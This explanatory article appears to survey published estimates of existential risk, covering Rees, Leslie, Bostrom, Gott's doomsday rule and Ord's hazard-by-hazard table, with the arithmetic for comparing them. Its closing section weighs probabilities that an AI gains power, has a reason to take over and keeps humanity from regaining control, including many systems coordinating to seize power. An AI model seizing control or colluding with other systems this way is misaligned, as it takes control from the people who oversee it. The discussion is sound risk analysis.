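# Published estimates of existential risk: the numbers, what they rest on and how they are compiled

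## What the estimates measure and how they can be compared

An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. Since the 1990s, philosophers, scientists and survey organisers have published probabilities for it, sometimes as one total and sometimes for individual causes such as nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence. Nobody has observed such a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. The estimates rest on philosophical argument, models, partial historical records and a great deal of personal judgement.

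Three of these estimates are famous. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees (2004) put the odds that our present civilisation survives to the end of the century at "no better than 50-50". The philosopher John Leslie wrote in *The End of the World* (1996) that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for the next five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". The reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996) found this a relief after so much gloom. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that his best guess was a one in six chance that humanity fails to get through the century with its potential intact.

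Rees's 50%, Leslie's 30% and Ord's 17% can't be ranked to show who is most pessimistic, because they are estimates of different things. Rees was estimating whether a civilisation would survive to 2100, Leslie whether all humans would die within 500 years, and Ord whether humanity would lose its long-term potential within a hundred years. Rees and Leslie also gave bounds ("no better than", "as high as"), so their risks are at least 50% and at least 30%, while Ord gave a best guess. An article on the site of IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, nevertheless puts Leslie's figure and Rees's in consecutive sentences.

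### Four outcomes

Extinction is the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe is a broader category, which *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines to include premature extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of the potential for a good future. The paper describes four classes: humanity goes extinct; it survives but never reaches technological maturity, meaning close to the maximum possible productivity and control over nature; it reaches maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair; or it reaches maturity with good prospects and then ruins them. Ord defines existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

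Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes existential catastrophes that involve no extinction. In one, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves a small population at subsistence level and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Human extinction might also occur without an existential catastrophe. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, mentions researchers who think it might be a good thing if computers replaced all humans. On Greaves's account, whether that extinction would be an existential catastrophe depends on whether the computers have what made humans matter. Leslie doubts that computers would be conscious at all.

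A global catastrophe is a worldwide disaster from which humanity may recover, and authors set different thresholds for how severe it must be. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord mentions a definition that requires at least 10% of the people alive at the time to die. The Black Death may have met this definition, since it killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, though European civilisation did not collapse.

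Rees's outcome, the end of present civilisation, is the vaguest of the four. In a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everybody. He argues that the difference between these wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the war that kills everybody eliminates humanity's entire future. If the surviving 1% rebuilt over some thousands of years, the 99% war would have ended present civilisation but might have left humanity's long-term potential intact.

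| Case | Global catastrophe (10% deaths) | End of present civilisation | Existential catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills one person in ten; societies recover | Yes | No | No | No |
| A war kills 99%; the survivors eventually rebuild | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A war kills 99%; the survivors never rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A world dictatorship takes power bloodlessly and for ever | No | Debatable | Yes | No |
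| Everybody dies this century, without successors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

So someone could accept Rees's 50% and still put extinction at 1% without contradiction. His figure isn't strictly an upper limit on Ord's either, because a permanent dictatorship, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe, could keep much of present civilisation running.

People often confuse these outcomes. Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot* lists an edition of Rees's book with the subtitle *The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, although the sentence in the book concerns civilisation. The headline *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* similarly misdescribes Ord's number, which is not for extinction alone. When Wiblin interviewed Ord, he introduced the estimates as chances of human extinction, and Ord widened them in his answer to include irrevocable collapse. Even Bostrom,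 who calls 10–20% a typical estimate of total existential risk this century, supports this with a note citing two figures for extinction alone.

### Horizon, conditions and the human response

An estimate's horizon is the period it covers. "By 2100" and "in the next hundred years" are close enough for most purposes, but it matters what has to happen before the deadline. Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return. For an asteroid, that is the last moment when people could have launched a deflection mission or begun to stockpile enough food. For climate change, it could come centuries before the resulting collapse. If that point fell in this century, Ord would include the catastrophe in this century's risk, but an author who dates catastrophes by their deaths would not.

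Some estimates are conditional: they give the probability of an outcome on the assumption that something else happens first. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, gives as an example the chance that a full-scale nuclear war, if it came, would end human potential. To get the unconditional risk from that cause one has to multiply by the chance of the war:

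$$P(\text{catastrophe from the event}) = P(\text{event}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{event})$$

Ord's 10% estimate for artificial intelligence is the product of two others: about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. A forecaster who agreed with Ord on both but published only the 20% would seem to put the risk twice as high as he does.

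Estimates also depend on what they assume people will do to reduce the danger. A business-as-usual estimate assumes no extra effort. Ord's estimate of one in six includes the effect of further effort, because he expects humanity to take the largest risks more seriously as the technologies mature and near misses accumulate. His business-as-usual guess is about one in three.

By contrast, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in their review *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, generally read estimates as assuming business as usual, with mitigation continuing at roughly its level when the author made the estimate. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk, though not always, because economic development can also make global systems more fragile. Their reading would be wrong by a factor of two for Ord's estimates.

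Ord prefers the unconditional number because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays at today's level or that it follows today's trend. His objection seems right, but he concedes that the unconditional number has to allow for whether people follow the advice in his book. The business-as-usual figure, one in three, is arguably more useful for deciding how much effort the problem deserves, and Ord himself says it should perhaps be the headline, because it is closer to the amount of risk that a serious effort could remove.

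An author may lower an estimate because people have made the world safer, or because the author has learned that the danger was always smaller than previously thought. Ord finds that both have happened with climate change. Action has cut emissions below business-as-usual levels, and newer evidence suggests that temperature responds less strongly to emissions than he had feared.

### What a probability means when the event has never happened

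A probability can be read as a frequency, meaning how often something has occurred in a long run of observations, or as a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects something. Statisticians call the second reading Bayesian, in which a person starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. Beard and colleagues note that this reading dominates the study of existential risk. Bostrom defines the relevant probability as the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence available now. In his example, a cave happens to be empty, but if you can't tell whether a hungry lion lives in it, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in.

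Estimates of asteroid risk can combine long-run frequencies, evidence about a particular century and judgement. According to Ord, astronomers put the chance of an impact by a ten-kilometre asteroid at about one in 1.5 million in an average century, which is close to a pure frequency. For the next century the figure is at most about a hundredth of that, because astronomers have plotted the orbits of the large asteroids they know and none is on course to hit us. This evidence lowers the estimate for the next century without changing the long-run frequency. Both figures are probabilities of impact, and turning either into a probability of extinction requires a judgement about whether humanity would survive, which no record can settle.

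The observed frequency of human extinction is necessarily zero, because nobody would be around to record a different result. Beard and colleagues discuss this bias under the name "anthropic shadow". They also point out that when evidence is scarce, a Bayesian estimate depends heavily on the starting belief. In most sciences, data soon outweigh that belief. There is so little data on extinction that two careful people who start with very different estimates can continue to disagree widely.

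Nobody can check the estimates directly against outcomes, either. To check a weather forecaster, you collect the days on which she gave a 70% chance of rain and see whether it rained on about 70% of them. An estimate of extinction this century concerns a single event, and nobody would be left to check it if that event occurred. Survival would be only weak evidence for one estimate over another. Ord's estimate of one in six implies an 83% chance of a century without existential catastrophe, and a rival estimate of one in a thousand implies a 99.9% chance. Such a century would therefore favour the rival by a factor of only 1.2, although the two risk estimates are more than a hundredfold apart. Catastrophes short of extinction would leave witnesses, but Greaves observes that they could not be certain that the catastrophe was existential. A world dictatorship that looks permanent, for example,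 might still fall. Critics can still examine the reasoning behind an estimate, its consistency with the author's other estimates, and perhaps the author's record on forecasts that can be checked.

### Converting between horizons

Estimates over different periods need a common one, and a century is the usual choice. Suppose the risk is the same every year and call it $r$. Surviving $n$ years means surviving each of them in turn, so if the total risk over the period is $P$, then $1-P = (1-r)^n$. Rearranging gives the yearly risk, and running that forward for a hundred years gives the century equivalent:

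$$r = 1-(1-P)^{1/n} \qquad\qquad P_{100} = 1-(1-P)^{100/n}$$

For Leslie's estimate, $P$ is 0.30 and $n$ is 500. The yearly risk is $1-0.7^{1/500}$, about 0.07%, and the century equivalent is $1-0.7^{1/5}$, about 6.9%. Dividing 30% by five would give 6%, which is too low because humanity can go extinct in a later century only if it has survived the earlier ones. The formula can also convert a yearly risk into a century risk. Bostrom cites a British government review that assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which comes to 9.5% a century. Rees's estimate hardly changes because it already covered nearly a century.

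All of this assumes that the risk is constant, which is fairly reasonable for natural hazards. Ord told the podcast Clearer Thinking that he puts natural risk at around one in 10,000 a century, and at a constant rate this means lasting about 10,000 centuries, or a million years. There is no good reason to expect technological risk to be constant, and the assumption makes a large difference to how Leslie's 30% over five centuries converts to a risk for the first century. If the risk starts high and roughly halves each century, the first century carries about 17%, which is close to Ord's overall figure. If it starts low and roughly doubles each century, the first century carries about 1%. The formula gives 6.9% in both cases because it uses only the five-century total.

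Extrapolating a short-term estimate to a longer period is just as error-prone. A constant risk of one in six per century gives a 60% chance of catastrophe within five centuries, but Ord does not expect the rate to stay constant. He thinks such high risk can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either reduce it or fail to survive. Low rates compound too. At a constant 1% a century, the chance of surviving the 2,000 centuries that *Homo sapiens* has existed would be about two in a billion.

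### Combining hazards

A similar rule turns separate hazards into a total. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if the hazards are independent and hazard $i$ has probability $p_i$ over the same horizon, the survival probabilities multiply:

$$P_{\text{total}} = 1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_k)$$

For small risks, the rule gives nearly the same result as adding. Ord gives 1 in 10 for unaligned artificial intelligence and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics; the sum is 13.3% and the rule gives 13.0%. The difference grows when the risks are larger or more numerous. Ten hazards of 10% each add up to 100%, but the rule gives 65%.

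Leslie refused to combine his separate risks, arguing that the total could not exceed 100%. The electrical engineer Ronald Bracewell, who reviewed him in Times Higher Education, objected that actuaries routinely combine risks of death. Bracewell is right about the arithmetic, since the product rule cannot give a total above 100%. But the rule requires separate probabilities for the same outcome over the same period, and the hazards must be independent.

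The rule also affects how much removing a single hazard improves the chance of survival. Eliminating a 10% risk raises that chance by ten percentage points if it is the only risk, but by only five points if the other risks together pose a 50% chance of catastrophe. The philosopher Elga agrees that this effect is very small when all the risks are close to zero.

The weak point in combining estimates is the assumption that hazards are independent. Two hazards at 10% each give a total of 19% if they are independent, 10% if the same crisis would always cause both, and 20% if they can never occur together. Great-power war is a realistic example of a shared cause. Ord thinks it contributes more than one percentage point of existential risk over the century, but he puts the risk from nuclear war at only one in a thousand, so most of that contribution must come from its effect on other hazards. Adding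 great-power war to his list as a separate hazard would therefore count the same risk twice.

Adding estimates together can also understate the total risk. CSER divides risk into a hazard, a vulnerability to it, and an exposure that connects the two. A nuclear war that humanity survives could wreck the hospitals and food supplies people would need to survive the next pandemic. If one author estimates the risk from nuclear war alone and another the risk from pandemics alone, neither figure includes that sequence, and the true total may be higher than their sum. CSER advises against combining estimates without carefully reviewing how they might interact.

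## Personal estimates of total risk: Leslie, Gott, Bostrom and Rees

The best-known early estimates of total risk came from the doomsday argument, overall judgement or both, rather than from combining separate hazards. Leslie and the astrophysicist Richard Gott used the doomsday argument, which draws conclusions about humanity's future from how much of its history has already happened, though Leslie's figure also rests partly on judgement. Bostrom and Rees considered the dangers as a whole and gave a number without stating a procedure for deriving it.

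### The doomsday argument

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom uses two identical urns to explain an argument that the cosmologist Brandon Carter devised and that Leslie first set out clearly in print in 1989. One urn contains ten balls, numbered 1 to 10, and the other a million, numbered 1 to 1,000,000. You choose an urn by tossing a coin, draw a ball at random and get number 7. You should now be 99.999% sure that you chose the urn with ten balls, because a 7 is a hundred thousand times as likely to come from it.

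In the doomsday argument, humanity takes the place of the urn. Number all humans in order of birth and call your own number $r$. Let $N$ be the total number of humans who will ever live. Form a view about $N$ from what you know of nuclear weapons, asteroids and other threats, while ignoring your own birth number. Then assume that you are equally likely to have any number from 1 to $N$, which Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption. Your chance of having the number you do have is $1/N$, and this is larger when the total is smaller. Bayes' theorem therefore tells you to shift your belief towards smaller totals:

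$$P(N \mid r) \propto P(N) \times \frac{1}{N} \qquad (N \ge r)$$

Bostrom illustrates this with a birth number of about 60 billion and only two possible totals, 200 billion and 200 trillion. If the evidence about threats leaves you 5% confident in the smaller total, the odds on it are 1 to 19. Your birth number is a thousand times as likely under the smaller total, so the odds become 1,000 to 19, and your confidence that humanity will end comparatively soon rises from 5% to 98%.

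The shift is large, but the result still depends on the starting belief. Someone who began at 0.01% would end at only 9%. The argument can't produce a probability of extinction without a prior from another source.

Philosophers disagree sharply about whether the doomsday argument works. Smith (1998), in *John Leslie, The End Of The World*, quotes Antony Flew, who found it "manifestly valid". Bostrom reports that most people who first hear the argument think something must be wrong with it. He believes it ultimately fails, but thinks several of the published refutations fail too.

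### Gott's rule

Gott developed his version from a visit to the Berlin Wall, as he recounts in *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997). In 1969 the wall was eight years old. Gott had come at no special moment in its history, so he reasoned that there was a 50% chance he was seeing the middle half of its life. If so, it would last for another 2⅔ to 24 years, between a third of its current age and three times that age. The wall came down 20 years later, within that range.

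The general rule follows from the same assumption. Let $f$ be the fraction of a thing's total life that is already over. For a random visitor, $f$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The future will be more than $Y$ times as long as the past only if $f$ is below $1/(1+Y)$, so:

$$P(\text{future} > Y \times \text{past}) = \frac{1}{1+Y}$$

For a 95% interval, Gott leaves out the first and last 2.5% of the lifetime, which puts the future at between 1/39 and 39 times the length of the past. Gott (1993) applied this to *Homo sapiens*, which he took to be about 200,000 years old, and concluded that our species would last at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million.

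For one century, $Y$ is 100/200,000, or 0.0005, and the same formula gives a probability of extinction of $1 - 1/1.0005$, about 0.05%. That is one chance in 2,000, about five times Ord's estimate for natural hazards alone.

Gott nevertheless urged his readers to colonise space very soon. Much of this urgency comes from applying the rule to the human spaceflight programme, which is younger than our species. The programme was 32 years old in 1993, so under the rule it had a 76% chance of ending within a century. Gott feared that humanity would lose the ability to settle other planets long before it needed them.

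He has also tested the rule. On the day his paper appeared, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 1997, 36 had closed, all within the predicted limits. He later reported in *Space Longevity* that the 95% interval had held for 94.55% of the 313 world leaders in power on the day the paper appeared.

These tests show that the rule works for a large, mixed collection of things on an arbitrary date, but not that it gives the best estimate for any particular thing, especially one we know more about. Anyone who knew a leader's age and the date of the next election could make a better estimate. Bostrom imagines a terrorist who has the explosives ready to blow up Stonehenge tonight and would be foolish to forecast the monument's survival from its age. Bostrom made this objection in 1997, and the physicist Carlton Caves reached it independently in *Predicting Future Duration from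 Present Age*.

Gott argues that his estimate may be the best available because we have no actuarial data on intelligent species. We do lack such data, but we know a good deal about the dangers, and his rule uses none of that knowledge. It would have given practically the same 0.05% in 1900, before anyone had built a nuclear weapon.

### Years or births

Gott's figure is low because he counts in years. According to *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), he published another version in 1994 based on birth rank. Bostrom thinks births are the right unit. The population has grown so much that a randomly chosen human is far more likely to live late in our history so far than early in it, and counting years doesn't account for this.

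In *Apocalypse Now?*, the physicist Simpson (2016) counts births. He assumes that about 100 billion people have been born so far and that births will continue at about 140 million a year. The table applies Gott's formula to both units.

| | Counting years | Counting births |
|---|---|---|
| The past | 200,000 years | 100 billion births |
| The next century | 100 years | 14 billion births |
| Next century as a share of the past | 0.05% | 14% |
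| Probability of extinction within the century | 0.05% | 12% |
| 95% interval for the future | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 18 to 28,000 years |

The choice of unit accounts for nearly all of the difference. 100 billion births over 200,000 years average 500,000 a year. The present rate is 280 times that, so a century now accounts for 280 times as large a share of all human births as an average century in the past. The count of past births matters much less. Using Bostrom's 60 billion instead of 100 billion raises the risk for the century from 12% to 19%.

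Simpson's own calculation allows the number of past births to be up to three times higher or lower than 100 billion. It gives a 13% chance that humanity does not survive the twenty-first century. He summarises this as a risk of 0.2% a year, although 13% over the 84 years that remained is closer to 0.17%. He variously calls the same quantity a "global catastrophic risk" and an extinction risk, but the method can only estimate extinction risk because it forecasts how many observers are still to come, so it would not count a disaster that killed half of humanity and left the rest to recover.

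The forecast is for the number of births, so it tells us little about how long humanity will last unless the birth rate stays roughly constant. If people lived almost indefinitely and had few children, humanity could last for millions of years without exceeding the forecast number. Simpson concedes this, but notes that the objection fails if the forecast counts moments of experience instead of whole lives.

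Willard Wells, in *Apocalypse When?* (2009), put the risk higher still, at 0.3–0.4% a year, or 26–33% a century. Beard and colleagues found that doomsday arguments were behind estimates as different as under 2.5% over 5,100 years and 20% over the next century. They point out that authors could repeat the calculation with different assumptions to show how much the result depends on them, but seldom do.

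### Whether your existence is evidence

The main objection to the doomsday argument is that it ignores the fact that you exist. If more people ever live, there are more chances for you to be one of them. Your existence should therefore make you favour larger totals, in proportion to $N$, before you even consider your birth number. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated bibliography, traces this idea to a paper called *Doomsday Or: The Dangers of Statistics*, by Dennis Dieks, and lists a later proof that it cancels the doomsday shift exactly:

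$$P(N) \times N \times \frac{1}{N} = P(N)$$

In Bostrom's example, the fact that you exist multiplies the odds on the larger total by a thousand, and your birth number then divides them by the same factor, which brings you back to 5%.

Simpson replies that even if we should favour a universe with more observers, those observers need not belong to our civilisation. A universe could contain many observers because it has a few enormous civilisations or a great many small ones. The second kind of universe contains far more people with birth numbers like ours, since each civilisation that is large enough has one person with each number. Our birth number is therefore evidence for small civilisations, and the preference for more observers does not affect how large we should expect our own to be. Simpson also finds the objection paradoxical. If everybody reasoned that way, he argues, most people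 would believe that they lived unusually early in their civilisation's history, and most of them would be wrong.

Simpson's reply assumes that the total number of observers is fixed, so halving the average size of civilisations doubles their number. If the number of civilisations depends instead on something else, such as how many planets can support life, a universe of larger civilisations contains more observers overall. The preference for more observers then favours that universe again, and the cancellation still occurs. Accepting Simpson's 13% therefore requires accepting his view of how civilisations are distributed across the universe, for which there is no evidence beyond our own case.

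### Leslie's 30%

Leslie began with a review of threats. In an article of February 1996, a month before *The End of the World* was due to appear, he wrote that he had first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%. He called this a "guesstimate" but insisted that it was not arbitrary.

The dangers behind the 5% estimate include accidental nuclear war, engineered diseases, the loss of the ozone layer and a runaway greenhouse effect fed by methane from warming land and seabeds. He recalls that when myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits, and wonders whether a disease might do the same to humans. He also considers particle accelerators that might destroy the Earth or the galaxy. His book has a longer list, with entries for "something-we-know-not-what" under both natural and man-made disasters. The article gives no probability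 for any of these threats, so nobody can work out how they add up to 5%.

Leslie then applied the doomsday argument and raised his estimate from 5% to 40%. In the book, he puts the risk at 30% or more. According to Smith, Leslie explained privately that his estimate was 5% before the doomsday argument and 30% after it.

The argument alone does not produce 30% or 40%. Leslie says that if humanity dies out soon, about one in ten of all humans who ever live are alive today. If it survives for many centuries or spreads through the galaxy, the share might be one in 10,000. Our being alive now is therefore a thousand times as likely if humanity dies out soon, which would raise a 5% probability of early extinction to 98%, as in Bostrom's example. Raising it from 5% to 30% requires evidence that favours early extinction by a factor of only about eight.

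Smith reports that Leslie made the shift much weaker because he thought the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent. An urn already contains either ten balls or a million when you draw from it. If the future is still open, there may be no settled total of humans from which you are a random draw, so the comparison with the urn partly fails. This is a sensible reason to discount the argument, but nothing in Leslie's account explains why the figure should be eight instead of two or two hundred. His estimates of 30% and 40%, published about a month apart, suggest that he did not have a precise discount in mind.

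Leslie later drew a more cautious conclusion. In *The Risk that Humans Will Soon Be Extinct*, he wrote that there is controversy over how to apply the principle, but that humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy "cannot be high". This is more cautious because humanity could comfortably survive the next five centuries without colonising the galaxy.

### Bostrom's 25%

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom thought it would be a mistake to put the probability of existential catastrophe below 25%. Existential catastrophe is a broader outcome than extinction, which Leslie and Gott considered. The paper defines the probability of a risk as "the best current subjective estimate", so the figure is a personal judgment rather than a measured frequency.

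The 25% estimate also has no time horizon, so converting it to a risk per century requires assuming one. Spread evenly over two centuries, it is 13% a century; over a thousand years, it is under 3% a century. For the same reason, it does not conflict with the 10–20% for this century that Bostrom later called typical. Both could be right if a substantial part of the risk comes after 2100.

The paper reviews many possible disasters and then considers indirect evidence, such as the absence of any sign of other civilisations. No calculation connects this material to 25%. Bostrom believes that the doomsday argument fails, so it can hardly have contributed much. The figure is best read as a rough indication of how substantial he thought the risk was.

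### Rees's even odds

Rees's estimate runs to the end of this century, but the outcome it covers is unclear. He gives "our present civilisation on Earth" even odds of survival at best. South China Morning Post's *Scientists* quotes him warning in the same passage that technology "could jeopardise life's potential, foreclosing its human and post-human future". That would be an existential catastrophe, but his odds are only for the survival of present civilisation.

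In *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (Rees, 2003), an article about the book, Rees again wrote of a threat to "our civilisation". None of these statements sets a threshold for when a civilisation has ended, such as a number of deaths or a loss of technology, so a collapse from which people recovered within a few generations might count.

Rees's later comments fit this milder reading. In a Sunday Times interview, excerpted by CSER, about his later book *On the Future*, he expects a "bumpy ride through this century" and thinks "we will be lucky if we escape at least some catastrophic setbacks", giving social disruption as an example. The interviewer's summary is much darker, with humans making the entire planet lifeless, but Rees's quoted words do not go that far.

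Other people have turned Rees's estimate into one about extinction. In its description of the American edition, *Our final hour* (2003), the publisher claims that "humanity has a mere 50/50 chance of surviving the next century". Simpson cites Rees for a 50% probability of human extinction by 2100 and describes his own 13% as only slightly more optimistic than the earlier assessments. Rees's and Simpson's figures are for different outcomes, so they can't be ranked this way.

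Rees's book surveys nuclear, biological and environmental threats, with particular attention to what a few people could do by malice or mistake, and then gives even odds. It gives no intermediate probabilities, such as the chance of an engineered pandemic or the chance that civilisation would survive one, so Tickell had no particular step to dispute in his review. He doubted the estimate because he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", which is a difference in temperament.

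### One-sided bounds and distinguished authors

Leslie, Rees and Bostrom each gave only a lower bound on the risk, so a reader can't tell whether Bostrom, for example, would have found 30% or 80% more surprising. Gott's 95% interval is less rigorous than it looks, because it covers only the uncertainty about where we stand in human history and depends on his rule being right.

Such bounds often change when other people repeat them. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, warn that policymakers and the media often turn a range into a single prediction, for instance by quoting one end of it. Hedges also disappear. In his book, Leslie "feels inclined to say" that the chance of survival is perhaps as high as 70%, but in the article on IEET's site, he "argues that" the risk exceeds 30%.

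Rowe and Beard also distinguish between probabilities used to allocate resources and probabilities used to raise awareness, which need much less accuracy. The American subtitle of Rees's book begins "a scientist's warning", and as a warning his estimate needs only to be roughly right. It would be a mistake to treat it as a measurement in a cost-benefit calculation.

Bracewell complained that Leslie, after so much technical discussion, merely told readers what he felt inclined to say. With no procedure to check, readers have to decide how far to trust the person making the estimate. Reviewers understood this, and the philosopher A. C. Grayling opened *Apocalypse Now*, his review of Rees's book, by insisting that its provenance matters because Rees is a distinguished scientist and not another prophet of doom. But Rees is distinguished in cosmology, and his estimate depends mostly on what people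 will do with weapons, pathogens and machines. He admitted in his own article that a cosmologist's viewpoint on such matters might seem incongruous.

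## Ord's one in six, hazard by hazard

Ord's *The Precipice* gives a probability for each hazard as well as a total, so anyone who doubts the total can see which estimates produce it. Rees gave only an overall figure of even odds. Each of Ord's estimates is his best guess at the chance of an existential catastrophe from that cause within a hundred years. Aird's database of existential risk estimates (2020) lists most of them, and Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) discusses the others.

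| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Percentage | What it mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001% | Astronomical records |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | Impact records and known orbits |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Geological records |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | Humanity's survival so far, adjusted by judgement |
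| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Models of the aftermath, then judgement |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Models of warming, then judgement |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Judgement |
| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2% | Judgement |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | Judgement |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3% | Judgement |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10% | Surveys of researchers, then judgement |
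| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **16.7%** | |

Ord separates "naturally" arising pandemics from the natural hazards because air travel, medicine and other changes have altered how easily diseases arise and spread. His category "other environmental damage" includes overpopulation, exhaustion of critical resources and loss of biodiversity.

### What the total depends on

The human-made entries add up to about 19%, or one in 5.3. If the hazards are independent, their combined risk is 17.8%, or one in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's one in six. The natural hazards are too small to change either figure.

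Artificial intelligence, at 10%, accounts for more than half of the total, whether the total is the sum of the entries or Ord's stated one in six. All the entries except the four largest add up to about 0.3%, or one in 300. The entries that rest mainly on records contribute only about 0.01%. A reader could therefore accept everything Ord says about asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war and the climate and still reject nearly all of his total.

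Ord warns readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise, since he means them to show the right order of magnitude. In his caption he adds that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". A reader of Aird's post suggested that the factor of 3 might come from rounding to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between neighbouring powers of ten is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times the lower one, so a number that rounds to the right power of ten is off by at most a factor of about three.

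Even this much uncertainty changes the total a lot. If only the entry for artificial intelligence is wrong by a factor of three, the total lies between 12% and 36%. If every entry is wrong by that factor in the same direction, it lies between 6% and 47%. Aird was still surprised that Ord claimed so much precision, and thought that doubt about the order of magnitude might be appropriate even after a decade of research. For the largest entry, artificial intelligence at 10%, the true risk could be a hundred times lower but at most ten times higher.

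### How Ord arrived at the entries

For natural hazards such as asteroids, Ord adjusts long-run frequencies for what is known about the coming century. In *The Precipice Revisited* (Ord, 2024), he explains that he didn't give nuclear war a higher estimate partly because nobody knew of a scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to extinction, or had a solid account of how such a war could permanently end civilisation. Much of his climate estimate comes from the possibility that temperature responds to emissions far more strongly than expected.

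Ord's estimate for artificial intelligence starts from surveys in which researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Participants who were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks gave a date of 2138, a discrepancy Ord reports in a footnote. His other factor, a one-in-five chance that humanity loses control of its future if such machines arrive, is not based on comparable data.

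Ord's main scenario for artificial intelligence is a system that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow handover of power to machines and deliberate misuse. Aird couldn't tell whether the 10% includes these other two dangers. If it doesn't, his estimate of the overall risk from artificial intelligence should be higher than the table suggests.

The entry for other human-made risks combines five very different things: lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. The table gives only their combined chance of causing a catastrophe, which is 2%. At least one of them must therefore have a chance of about 0.4% or more, four times Ord's figure for nuclear war.

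Another reader of Aird's post objected to Ord's higher estimates in general, arguing that if engineered pandemics or unforeseen technologies had a 3% chance of killing everybody, we should already have seen smaller disasters of the same kind that killed, say, a tenth of humanity. Other readers replied that most of these dangers will come from technologies that don't exist yet, and that some may have no smaller version. Their reply explains why the absence of such disasters is weak evidence against 3%, but it gives no reason to choose 3% over 0.3%.

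Fodor (2020), in *Critical Review of The Precipice*, complains that Ord never explains in over 400 pages how he derived these probabilities. Ord answers that they "aren't simply an encapsulation of the information and argumentation in the chapters", since he knows more about the risks than he could distil into a few pages. Readers therefore have to trust his judgement on the entries that matter most, much as they do with Rees.

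The entries also reflect how Ord expects humanity to respond. His business-as-usual figure is one in three, which in the book he compares to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects people to remove one bullet before they pull the trigger. A critic who finds an entry too high may therefore disagree with him about the danger itself or about how well people will respond to it.

### Fodor's reassessment

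Fodor re-estimated the two largest named risks on Ord's list by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. He put existential risk from unaligned artificial intelligence at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's estimate, and extinction risk from engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, about 17,000 times lower. He asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously and presented them mainly to show how far he disagreed with Ord.

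The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied in the comments on Fodor's review with his own probability for each step, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Fodor | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| People develop AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything this century | 50% | 80% |
| The AI gains the power to take over | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to take over | 10% | 30% |
| Humanity dies out or never regains control | 10% | 99% |
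| **Product** | **0.05%** | **1.2%** |

The last step alone accounts for a tenfold difference. Fodor argues that a takeover need not last, because a superintelligent system could change its goals, as humans have changed theirs within the limits set by evolution. Shah thinks a system misaligned enough to subjugate humanity is very unlikely to change its mind later and stop.

They also disagree about how easily an AI could gain power. Fodor points out that Hitler and Stalin weren't the greatest minds of their generation and rose by winning loyalty and scheming within existing institutions, which a machine without a body might find hard. Shah replies that whatever ability lets someone dominate the world, future AI systems may have more of it than humans do.

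Shah's figure for the third step shows why such chains can give estimates that are too low. If a single system gained the power to take over, it probably took people by surprise, and in that case they are less likely to have made its goals safe. The third step is therefore more likely if the second has happened, which is easy to miss when judging each step separately. Shah considers a different route more likely, in which many systems want power and coordinate to take it. He gives that a 10% chance if the technology arrives, which raises his product to about 8%, close to Ord's 10%.

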